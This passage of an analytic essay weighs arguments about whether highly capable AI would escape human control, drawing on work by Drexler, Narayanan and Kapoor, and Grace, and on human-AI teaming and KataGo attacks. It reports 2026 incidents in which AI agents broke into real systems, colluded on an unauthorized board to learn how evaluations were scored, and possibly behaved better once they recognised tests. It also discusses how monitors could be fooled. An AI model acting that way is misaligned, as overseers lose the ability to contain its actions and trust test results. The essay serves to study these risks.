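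Those tests take time, no matter how fast the AI thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an ASI would learn more from existing data, leave wide margins for error in its designs, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people.

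The more general reply is that an AI can outdo people without knowing everything, and outdoing them is all it has to do. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's article note that people cope with chaotic weather by preparing for whatever comes. One imagines an AI that matches ten trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed but still cannot predict next month's weather. This is a sound defense of the claim that AI can be far more capable than people, since people face the same limits.

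The argument gives less support to the claim that AI would win. To keep control, people need only notice and interrupt an AI's plans, not match them. Another reader points out that someone who keeps checking and correcting a system can counteract outside interference with much less intelligence than the interference required. Slow experiments help people who are watching an AI, even though they don't help human scientists stay ahead of it. If a new weapon takes six months of laboratory work, people have six months to discover the project, however fast the AI thinks. This delay protects people most when the AI has to develop new technology in secret, and very little once they have put it in charge of the laboratories.

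## The case that capability and loss of control are separate

The argument that AI far more capable than people would escape their control assumes that the AI would be an agent pursuing its own aims over a long time. AI might reach superhuman ability without being such an agent. People might also lose control to AI that never becomes superhuman.

### Superhuman ability as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a collection of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Together, the services could cover everything people want done, including developing new services. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services", and he means "comprehensive" to be as broad as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

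Drexler's clearest example is translation. A translation system translates a text, and then its task is finished. The best possible system might know more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, since all of these help with difficult passages. But training it to be efficient as well as accurate discourages it from spending computing power on anything except the translation. He therefore thinks that training a system very hard for one task restricts what it does.

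An AI translation system that finishes its task in four seconds does not need to be running next year to do it, which weakens the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist its operators. Drexler accepts that an agent with open-ended goals about the distant future would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, but he denies that a highly intelligent AI necessarily has such goals.

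He expects automated AI research to bring services to superintelligent levels. If progress in AI eventually lets machines speed up or take over every human task, that includes the AI research people still do. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, but no single system rewrites itself. Some services invent training methods while others write tests or lay out chips, and each can stay the same until its developers replace it.

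Drexler thinks people overlook the possibility that a system can be competent without continuing to learn, because human learning and competence normally go together. Yet even a human expert who could no longer form memories might still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely train a system, stop the training and release a version that no longer changes. This means people can test a very capable system without it changing during the tests.

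Separate services can also check one another. Suppose five AI reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw in a design 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it in about one case in 3,000, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, all five miss it in one case in five. Drexler therefore wants diverse systems, and he thinks any conspiracy among them would be fragile.

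He also distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", a term he takes from Bostrom. An AI has a superpower only if its ability in some strategic area, such as hacking or economic production, substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined at the time. Drexler thinks superintelligence reliably brings supercapabilities, but that it brings superpowers only if everyone else is far behind. If people had already used superintelligent services to test and strengthen their defenses, a hostile agent that came later would not have that lead.

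Drexler does not think such a world would be safe by default. He sees no sharp boundary between services and agents, and he warns that interacting services might produce agent-like behavior that nobody planned. Anyone with access to a service that builds AI could ask it for an autonomous agent, perhaps one that makes as much money as possible. He expects people to build general-purpose agents eventually unless others actively prevent it. His model gives good reason to think that superhuman ability does not require an uncontrollable agent, but it does not show that people will avoid building one.

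### Withholding power from capable AI

Drexler focuses mainly on how developers build AI, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pay more attention to what people let it do. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, as Patel does, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. Writers who fear superintelligence usually assume that very capable AI will become powerful, so they rely on alignment to make it use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to increase indefinitely, but they put little trust in alignment and instead want people to limit the power that AI gets.

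Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it when a measurement passes a safe limit, and make its actions reversible. Simpler, more reliable AI can monitor more capable but less predictable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong to having a person approve every decision. They argue that reviewers would end up approving decisions without scrutiny, or that the systems they review would lose out to competitors without reviewers.

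Slow adoption gives people time to set up these safeguards. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to learn to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand road tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test AI on minor jobs before giving it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes instructions too literally, but a weaker answer to the fear of one that behaves well until it has power. They call this kind of deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can try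 to catch it by examining a system's internals and using other AI.

That answer works only if the examiners are not much less capable than the AI they examine. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Vinding, count people's tools as part of human capability, and they doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If they are wrong, passing a test would be weak evidence of how a deceptive AI will behave later. They also leave out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions may be greatest.

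Another limit of slow adoption is that it protects people only from AI that somebody has to adopt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organizations to change how they work. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of an AI that breaks into a computer system from outside. They recommend resilience, which includes finding and fixing software flaws, screening synthetic biology orders, and helping poorly defended hospitals and power grids. They prefer this to restricting access to AI models because rivals can match the best models within months.

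*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats its account of how AI and society affect each other as the core of its thesis, and particular forecasts as secondary. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a gradual start would give people time to prepare, but they still wouldn't know how capable AI will be in 2060.

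By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. The 2025 essay said that keeping control requires no drastic policy interventions, but they now write that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

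Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI down. For example, they ask how to speed up clinical trials that delay new medicines. This could save many lives, but slow adoption was one of the safeguards in the original essay. Faster institutions will need stronger controls of other kinds to provide the same protection.

### What an AI needs besides intelligence

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts looks for gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe. She first argues that a system can reliably bring about an outcome without being an ideal maximizer, which would take every opportunity to achieve its goal, including seizing control of the world if that would help. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation. Nothing in those rules would lead it to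 look for strange new ways of keeping the house tidy.

Grace thinks customers may prefer this weaker kind of system. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strong maximizers tend to cause disasters, slightly weaker maximizers should cause smaller problems that put buyers off. She acknowledges that buyers also have reasons to want AI that can work out its own strategy, and she does not claim to know which incentive is stronger.

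Like Carlsmith and Vinding, Grace thinks that individual intelligence explains little of human power. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann's help. So an AI somewhat smarter than any person would still be far less productive than a large organization. This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman machine, but a much weaker one against a takeover by billions of copies working together.

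An AI's power also depends on what people allow it to have. It may have no property, vote or legal rights, and the money it earns may go to its owners. People may also refuse to trust it with important work because they cannot tell what it values. Grace doubts that intelligence would always overcome such disadvantages. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but does not give them control over others.

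Grace argues that people vary widely enough in ability for such comparisons to be informative. In chess, for example, the best players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, and computers that reached amateur level in the 1950s did not beat the world champion until 1997. But this evidence covers only the human range, and a superintelligence would by definition be far outside it.

Grace also objects that the argument for catastrophe would imply that corporations will destroy humanity, which few people expect. Corporations, too, pursue goals, accomplish things no individual could, and have aims that differ from the public's. She considers the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and says the argument about AI would then have to include this difference. The difference would shrink as companies replaced their employees with AI, so the comparison is less reassuring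 about 2100 than about 2022.

Grace concludes that AI is a reasonable existential concern, but she does not see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Whether competition turns services into agents

The main reply to all three is that competition will push people to replace limited services with autonomous agents. An agent that acts on its own conclusions saves its user the time of reading advice and carrying it out. Gwern Branwen made this case in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and added that a system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn faster.

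Drexler expects this pressure to affect quick tactical decisions, such as those in missile defense and financial trading. He thinks strategy is different. American officials have planned and revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for an immediate response to an attack. A leader could have an AI adviser that offers only superb options, so even a hurried choice would do little harm. Leaders also generally prefer to keep their authority. However, Aguirre's executive, who clicks to approve whatever the AI recommends, has kept his authority but stopped using it.

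Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting accidents to discourage companies from doing so. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the safety leader, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But competition can also reward companies that neglect safety when harm is hard to trace to a product, as in their example of social media. Market pressure therefore best helps keep AI under human control when an accident is obvious and everyone knows who caused it.

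By late 2026, competition had made agents a central product of the leading AI companies. AI wrote most of those companies' code, and agents worked on long tasks alone or in large teams. This does not refute Drexler, whose services include agents with bounded tasks, but an agent that can run programs and use the internet for hours is much harder to confine than a translation service.

Elsewhere, people were adopting AI more slowly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses were using AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16 percent of US employees used it daily.

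A pilot program in Utah shows how cautious adoption can work. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The pilot fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will have to earn trust on minor tasks, but it also fits their critics' expectation that human review will shrink as AI succeeds. The AI can do little harm even when nobody checks its decisions, because it can prescribe only skin creams.

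Competition is already pushing companies to hand work over to AI in software, but much less so in medicine. The slower change in medicine is only partly reassuring, because the companies handing over work fastest include those that build the next generation of AI.

### Unstoppable AI without superintelligence

Loss of control does not require high intelligence. Viruses have none, yet people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) therefore defines a dangerous kind of AI by its effects. It calls AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that the people alive at the time could not stop or reverse even if they all agreed to act. The threshold therefore changes as people's ability to stop or reverse such changes does.

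A prepotent AI need not be an agent or be better than people at most cognitive tasks, so a test of general intelligence would be a poor way to find one. Critch and Krueger suggest that a large enough advantage in developing technology independently, replicating quickly, or influencing people might be enough by itself. They also warn that developers might not recognize such a system before releasing it.

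Replication could matter more than intelligence. Suppose the number of copies of a program doubles every day and people then delete 40 percent of them. The number grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 a day, so 1,000 copies become about 237,000 in 30 days. If people delete 60 percent, the daily factor is 0.8, and about one copy is left after 30 days. The program is equally intelligent in both cases, but people find and remove its copies faster in the second.

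Real programs would run out of computers to copy themselves to, and people could disconnect machines or fix the flaws that let the copies spread, so fast early growth is not enough to make a program prepotent. But the example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience, because better defenses can let people keep control of an AI even when they cannot change its aims.

### Institutions that stop needing people

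People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, institutions can function without people and have less reason to serve them.

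A government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work would lose 20 percent of its revenue if a quarter of the workforce went on strike. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, and human work brought in only 4 percent, the same strike would cost the government 1 percent. Citizens might keep the right to vote, but they would lose one of the ways they have made governments respect it.

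Kulveit and his co-authors expect losses of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI that produces most news and entertainment could shape what voters want. Aligning each AI with its user would not solve the problem, because every system could do what its owner asked while the combined result left most people with no influence. This differs from Aguirre's slow executive, whose staff work around him, because nobody has to disobey an order.

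AI could replace people without being superintelligent, as long as it is good enough and cheap enough. It would still have to do most of the work that institutions now need from people, and the adoption figures from 2026 are far below that level. Even then, people would not necessarily lose their influence. Norway has remained a democracy despite its great oil wealth, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Countries that want the same result with AI may have to secure people's influence while governments still depend on their work.

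If a few owners direct all the AI, most people have lost power to those owners, but humans still control the AI. An AI economy would be beyond human control only if even the owners could not change its course, perhaps because any owner who slowed down would lose everything to a rival.

### The break-ins of 2026

Current AI has acted outside the limits people set for it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which published an independent investigation in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

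The agents' methods went out of bounds even though the evaluation was a bounded task. That is a problem for Drexler's model, because even a system with a short-term goal may break rules to achieve it. The message board also shows that the separation can fail when people rely on separate systems to check one another. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's claim that conspiracies are fragile, because he had in mind diverse systems that developers set up to compete and find one another's mistakes.

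Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The incidents also show that an ordinary safeguard, keeping a system away from what it does not need, works only if people configure the barrier correctly.

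Confusion about what was real does not explain every incident. In another July test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model this did not lower the rate of attacks, even though when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

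The AI in these incidents was well short of superintelligence, since even the leading models of 2026 still failed at much ordinary professional work. The incidents are strong evidence that AI can act against its operators' wishes long before it becomes superintelligent. The models crossed boundaries, but any loss of control was temporary, because people discovered what had happened, investigated it and could still shut the models down. In November, California sued OpenAI over its safeguards, as governments often do after accidents with other technologies.

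It is harder to tell whether the problem is getting better. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's scenario, but their output also more often described it as a test. The attacks may have declined because the models became safer, or only because they got better at recognizing tests.

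## Whether people working with AI keep pace with AI alone

People can fall behind an AI in their ability to match it, check it or direct it. Matching means producing work as good as the AI's, checking means telling its good work from its bad, and directing means choosing what it works on and getting the intended result. The people who investigated the break-ins of 2026 had to work out what the models had done, but they did not have to be better hackers than the models. A patient directs a surgeon by agreeing to an operation, but could not perform it and usually cannot check whether it was done well.

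Premise 5, that people have not advanced comparably, is mainly about matching. Control depends more on checking and directing.

### Chess and Go

The world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played a match against Veselin Topalov, whom he had recently beaten 4–0 in rapid games, with both men using computers. They drew 3–3, because the computers cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

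In 2005, a "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at getting their programs to look deeper into the right positions. They could not play as well as a grandmaster or a chess program, but they could direct several programs and compare the results.

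Teams of people and chess engines still had an edge in 2014, when they won 53 games in a large freestyle event and engines playing alone won 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly in *Wired*. By the late 2010s, engines alone were doing as well as the best teams, though the exact year in which people stopped adding anything is unknown. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. That may be partly because chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, which would leave a human partner nothing to add.

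A person who improves one engine's play can worsen a stronger engine's play, even with the same skill. Suppose someone reviews 1,000 of an engine's moves, corrects half of the bad ones and wrongly overrules 1 percent of the good ones. If 100 moves are bad, the reviewer fixes 50 and spoils 9. If a better engine makes only 10 bad moves, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils about 10. To stay useful, reviewers have to make fewer false corrections as the engine makes fewer mistakes.

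Go offers better evidence that people can learn from AI. Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and those new moves were better than new moves had been before 2016.

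The professionals learned from the same program that graded their moves, so some of the improvement could come from memorizing moves it rated highly. But they had to play these moves without its help. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, distinguish a tool that does a task for someone from an enhancement that improves the person's own abilities. A calculator is usually a tool. What Go professionals learned is closer to an enhancement, and they would keep it if every Go program stopped working. It is therefore safer to include in an estimate of what people can do than help from an AI that might stop cooperating.

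Even with this improvement, professionals remained far weaker than the programs. Around the start of 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against top players, and that May it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AI raised the standard of human play in Go, but by much less than the programs themselves improved.

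### Decisions, writing and medicine

Outside games, the broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It compared teams of people and AI with people alone and with AI alone, using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They report nearly the same pattern from an almost entirely different set of experiments.

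| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Team compared with people alone | g = +0.64 | g = +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average human-AI team does better than about 70 percent of people working alone. But a g of −0.35 puts the average team at about the 36th percentile of results from whichever partner, the person or the AI, was better alone.

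Team performance depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 review, teams beat both partners when people were stronger (g = +0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one experiment on bird photographs, people alone identified 81 percent correctly, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example of the opposite result, in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the team 69 percent. As with the chess reviewer, people who are worse than the AI at a task also tend to be worse at knowing when to overrule it.

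Teams' losses were mostly on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and their gains were on creative work such as writing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have suggested that teams were improving. The 2026 results make that less likely, but they do suggest that teams do better when people and AI handle different parts of a job. Vaccaro and colleagues warn, though, that such experiments may differ in other ways too.

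Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 review come from experiments that also tested AI alone, so the evidence that human-AI teams do worse than AI alone is much more limited than the evidence that AI helps people. Most of the experiments are also too short for people to learn a new way of working. However, the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which often test outdated models. If teams do worse than AI alone mainly when the AI is stronger than the people, better models should make that result more common.

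Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it.

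Physicians did better in a second trial by the same group, published in 2025, which asked 92 of them how they would treat patients, a question that usually has several reasonable answers. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. So people working with an AI can sometimes match it, although in this trial they did not measurably improve on its performance alone.

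Physicians also have trouble catching AI's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when the suggestions were incorrect. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Using AI may weaken the skills people need to check its work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so some other change may explain the drop. If AI was the cause, it weakened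 the skills of these doctors, who used it as they worked, whereas it had improved the play of Go professionals, who studied it and then played without it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies that prime numbers stay close to their expected pattern. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

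Alpöge's main contribution was to direct Claude's work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a much simpler "toy setting", and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, Claude suggested applying a construction called a theta lift √X times for a sum of length X, or 1,000 times for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. The later steps also relied on areas of number theory that he had not mastered, so he became less able to direct the work as it went on.

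It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's direction mattered. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. An earlier attempt gives this argument some support. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, but had produced a different new result. It recommended that a human number theorist validate the finding. But the two attempts differ in more than Alpöge's guidance. His timeline, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the finished proof on November 16, so the second attempt had a result to build on that the first lacked.

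The proof also had to be checked. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument against the basic rules of logic. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 23 years of full-time work just to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

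The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts review by hand. The certification rests on four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran all of it without errors and got the same exported proof.
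3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Only the first check depends on people understanding mathematics, and it covers a short statement rather than 17 million lines. But it is essential, because a computer cannot check whether a correctly written statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a statement that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers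 include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This kind of mismatch happens in practice. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Statements can also be very long. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions. Someone has to check these too, because an error in one could make a valid proof worthless.

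The checks let mathematicians trust a result that none of them had managed to produce in 167 years. They might eventually have produced it themselves. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, though Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

Trusting the result is also easier than understanding it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) is trying to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. His draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied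 on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

AI is helping to close that gap. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in a little over five weeks at the same rate. Human experts had already worked through an AI proof of a weaker result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). People may therefore come to understand this proof too, but only after they have already trusted it.

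Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to do more of the checking themselves. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument from one model to two or three others and asking them to find flaws in it. He then reads it critically himself, because the models' errors are not independent. This is slower than having a formal proof to check, and it works only as long as he can judge whether the argument is correct.

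The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence here that people can safely use work far beyond their own ability. It depends on an unusual feature of mathematics: a simple program, such as Lean's proof checker, can check whether a proof is valid however hard it was to find. No such program can tell whether a medical policy or research plan is good, so people will have to judge AI's work on those without one.

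### Whether the weaker side can still win

People who cannot match an AI may still be able to exploit its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

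The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo badly misjudges the safety of circular groups, so it usually fails to defend the ring until it is too late and loses the whole ring at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The same method worked against other top programs.

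The attacking program beat KataGo, and KataGo beat every professional, but ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program. A single scale of ability cannot describe these results, which counts against premise 6, that a large lead in ability brings power.

Tseng and colleagues tested three later defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won between about 78 and 91 percent of games against the defended programs, mostly with variations on the same ring. If developers cannot remove a known weakness from a program that plays one board game, they will probably find it hard to remove every weakness from a general AI.

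The attack on KataGo is only partly good news for people who want to keep control. Researchers found it with another AI, after a very large number of practice games against a copy of KataGo that could not change in response. People might not get that opportunity with a dangerous AI. The systems people rely on could also have such weaknesses. If an older, trusted AI monitors a newer one, the newer one might find a trick that the monitor reliably misses.

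A head start can also make up for a lack of ability. In 2016, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, played four games against the engine Komodo with small advantages such as an extra pawn or several free moves at the start. He drew three and lost one. In 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, a much weaker player than Nakamura, won a six-game match against Komodo 5–1 when the engine started each game without a knight.

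A knight is usually counted as 3 of the 39 points of material each side starts with, or less than 8 percent. Without that advantage, Smerdon would have had almost no chance. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every 101 games. A modest material advantage can therefore outweigh a very large difference in skill.

The head start people need depends on the opponent. Versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained for games in which they start with fewer pieces avoid simple exchanges and set more traps. They have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting a knight down. In Go, Lee Sedol played three games against the South Korean program HanDol in December 2019. He won one and lost one with a two-stone head start, and lost the game he played without one.

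### Why games may mislead

AI may be stronger at games than elsewhere, partly because a program can practice a game millions of times. Chess and Go also involve no hidden information or luck, so an advantage in skill matters more than it would in a war or a market.

Games also leave out most of what keeps people in charge of machines. Nakamura could not win by switching Komodo off, asking a second engine for help or changing the rules. People today have a far larger advantage than an extra knight, because they can do all of these things and also own the factories, power plants and data centers that AI depends on.

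However, games can make people look safer than they are. Pelrine could lose a game to KataGo and try again, while people who lost control of an AI might not get a second try. A chess engine has to wait for its opponent to move, but an AI in the world could act thousands of times before anyone responded. An engine that starts without a knight never gets it back, but people can give up their initial advantage over AI by putting it in charge of factories and data centers because it runs them better.

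## How fast AI would pass from human level to far beyond it

The choice of baseline matters most if AI takes a long time to pull ahead. Suppose an AI scores 1 on some broad measure of cognitive work, the same as people using that year's tools, and later reaches 100. If the baseline stays fixed at the starting year, the AI's lead is 100 to 1 however long it took. Its lead over people at the time it reaches 100 depends on how much they have improved by then. The table assumes that people improve by a generous 5 percent a year and that AI improves by a steady percentage.

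| Time AI takes to go from 1 to 100 | People's score by then | AI's lead over people | AI's lead over its version from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 | 91 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 30 years | 4.3 | 23 to 1 | 1.17 to 1 |
| 70 years | 30 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |

If AI takes only two years to pass from human level to far beyond it, the fixed and moving baselines are almost the same. The people facing the AI are nearly the same people, with the same laws and much the same training, because even a medical degree takes longer than two years. Over 70 years, whole generations grow up with the technology, and schools, courts and companies have time to change.

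The last column matters because people might use an older AI that they trust to monitor a newer one. If they need a year of testing before they trust an AI, the monitor will be almost as capable as the newer AI when progress is slow, but only a tenth as capable if AI goes from 1 to 100 in two years.

### When each doubling pays for the next

The main reason to expect a fast transition is recursive self-improvement, but this feedback loop can also run at a steady pace or slow down. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) expresses the condition for acceleration in terms of *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. A doubling in quality is an improvement that helps as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI.

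Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of computers. Each time the software doubles, research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Therefore:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, the next doubling requires twice as much research, but the research goes twice as fast, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, research speed grows by more than the amount of research needed, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

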